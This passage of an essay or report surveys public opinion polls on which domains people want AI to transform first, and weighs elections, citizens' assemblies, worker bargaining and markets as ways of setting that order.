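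For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Kennedy, Yam and colleagues asked a representative sample of 5,023 US adults what role AI should play in various activities. Most people accepted at least a minor role for AI in forecasting the weather (74%), detecting financial crime (70%), developing medicines (66%) and identifying criminal suspects (61%), but only 46% accepted one in mental health support. About two-thirds wanted AI to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people on their faith in God.

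These figures measure tolerance more than enthusiasm, since no more than about a third of respondents wanted AI to play a big role in any of these areas. More people accept AI in weather forecasting than in drug development, but that may only mean that hardly anyone objects to using computers to forecast the weather.

A YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans, run for Anthropic in late 2025, is a better guide to priorities. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17 (Anthropic, 2026). Curing diseases came first (48%), followed by helping people with disabilities (36%). Therapy and reducing loneliness were among the least chosen.

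Within medicine, people seem more comfortable with AI in the laboratory than in charge of patients. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) found that people were open to AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis but generally wanted a person to review its work. About 47% expected AI to worsen patients' relationships with their doctors, while 10% expected it to improve them.

People are probably more willing to accept AI in their own learning than in children's schooling. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI how much of various everyday tasks they would hand over to it. Only 9.7% of answers about learning ruled out AI completely, the lowest share in any of the nine domains. These adults were answering for themselves, whereas thousands of New Yorkers signed a petition for a moratorium on AI in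 the city's schools.

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) asked about specific uses, including police facial recognition, cancer-risk assessment and mental-health chatbots. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI*, which argues for faster adoption, notes that people feel more positive about well-defined uses with tangible benefits, such as assessing cancer risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of the 3,513 UK residents in its survey said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. A government that regulates a use of AI may therefore make people want it sooner.

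People who already use AI answer differently. Anthropic used a version of Claude to interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Asked what AI would do for them if they could "wave a magic wand", 18.8% mostly wanted to do better work, and 13.7% wanted personal growth or emotional wellbeing. Only 9.4% put solving problems such as disease and poverty first.

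The interviewees were active users who volunteered, so their answers can't be taken as the public's. The question also asked what AI would do "for you", and Claude sorted each person's answer into a single category. A developer might put office work first after reading only these interviews, but medicine first after reading only the American poll.

Priorities in the interviews varied by region, so an order that suits one region may not suit another. Learning was the main hope of 14% of users in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide, and many mentioned teacher shortages or the cost of education.

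### What the answers depend on

People's answers change a lot when a survey describes a better AI. Harvard researchers Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults to rate occupations twice, once for AI as it is now and once for AI that outperforms people at lower cost. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. Opposition to automating clergy, childcare workers and therapists hardly changed, because people thought it was wrong however well AI performed. A government could treat most of the other objections as temporary, but probably not these moral ones.

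Progress in AI can also change opinions. In Shao and colleagues' survey in early 2025, one mathematician called AI "useless at this moment", and the experts rated mathematician as one of only two occupations where human involvement was mostly essential. By September 2026, leading mathematicians were objecting to AI companies using famous mathematical problems as a benchmark.

Some preferences may rest on mistaken beliefs about job loss. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average US worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Yet job postings and layoffs in the more exposed occupations showed no statistically significant response to the technology. The workers were predicting the future, so they may still be right. If they felt safer, though, they might be more willing to hand tasks to AI.

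Workers and customers can also want opposite things. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted more automation in travel than in any other domain, while travel clerks gave automating their work some of the lowest ratings in the Stanford survey. The clerks especially wanted to keep the task of tracing lost baggage. A traveller whose suitcase is missing at midnight might prefer an AI agent that answers at once. The clerks know the work better and may lose their jobs, but the traveller needs the suitcase back, so it isn't obvious whose preference should count for more.

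None of these surveys asks people to give up progress in one domain for progress in another. Anthropic's list of hopes comes closest, but respondents can choose medicine without giving anything up. A better question would be whether people would accept AI tutors a year later in return for cancer drugs a year sooner. Neither the roles Pew reported nor Wheeler and colleagues' nine domains include AI research, the domain that matters most in the strategic arguments.

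### Who may choose the order

At present a few AI companies make many of these choices by default. Anthropic writes that AI's direction "should not be set only by the companies building it". In its survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution. Independent experts were trusted most, at 43%. About 71% of respondents wanted the government involved, although only 20% trusted the federal government with such decisions.

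Another reason to give other people a say, besides distrust, is that AI can harm them without their consent. They may lose a job to it, or a police camera may misidentify them. Experts may know best which order is dangerous, but that knowledge isn't enough to decide how much danger is worth accepting for an earlier cure.

Elections are the most obvious way to give people a say in which domains AI transforms first, and some AI policies are very popular. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies. But a standard that applies to every company does little to set an order, and voters choose candidates for many reasons at once. Local elections may work better, because a school board or city council can decide about a single domain.

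Bargaining at work can be even more specific. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. Workers without a union may resist informally. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. But the survey counted using unauthorised AI tools as sabotage, which may show impatience with the company's tools rather than opposition to AI. Writer, one of the firms behind the survey, sells AI to businesses.

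A citizens' assembly could consider the trade-offs that polls leave out, because its randomly chosen members have time to hear evidence and debate it. Even so, the public may not have a single preferred order. Suppose a third of the members rank medicine first, then schooling, then transport. Another third rank schooling first, then transport, then medicine, and the rest rank transport first, then medicine, then schooling. Two-thirds then prefer medicine to schooling, two-thirds prefer schooling to transport, and two-thirds prefer transport to medicine. Whichever domain goes first, a majority would have preferred to start with a different one.

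People can also express a preference by refusing to use or buy AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that many already do, and quotes one of the researchers, Kate Devlin, who argues that people need meaningful ways to consent. A patient can avoid a chatbot at home but may have no choice about the AI that reads their scan, so the hospital's decision about what to buy matters more than the patient's preference.

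### Whether markets already ask people

A defender of the current arrangement could reply that companies don't decide alone, because they have to make things that people will pay for. Markets also measure how strongly people want something, which most polls don't, and they let a minority have what the majority dislikes. Pew Research Center (2026) found that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support. A majority might vote to take that use away, even if it helps those adults and harms nobody else.

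But what people will pay for is different from what they most want AI to do. Wheeler and colleagues asked about both. In the table, 0 means people want AI to do none of a task and 4 means they want it to do all of it.

| Domain | Average automation wanted (0–4) | Median one-time payment |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 |
| Learning | 2.26 | $10 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 |
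| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 |
| Workplace | 1.96 | $15 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $10 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $5 |

People ranked travel first for automation and workplace help sixth, but workplace help ranked first in willingness to pay and travel tied for last. A company that chose by willingness to pay would therefore start with workplace help. Among people willing to pay something, those who expected AI to save them money would pay more, but those who wanted more automation would not. The payments were hypothetical, and one person named $200,000, so the exact amounts matter less than the difference between the two rankings.

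Markets also give more weight to people with more money. At work the buyer is usually the employer, who may want to automate tasks that employees would rather keep. Some of the most valuable uses have hardly any individual buyers. For example, a system that detects a new pathogen protects people whether or not they pay for it.

Market demand is the most convincing guide to what AI should do first when the buyer bears nearly all the consequences, as with an AI agent that plans a holiday. It is a much weaker guide for police facial recognition, because the people the cameras scan aren't the customers.
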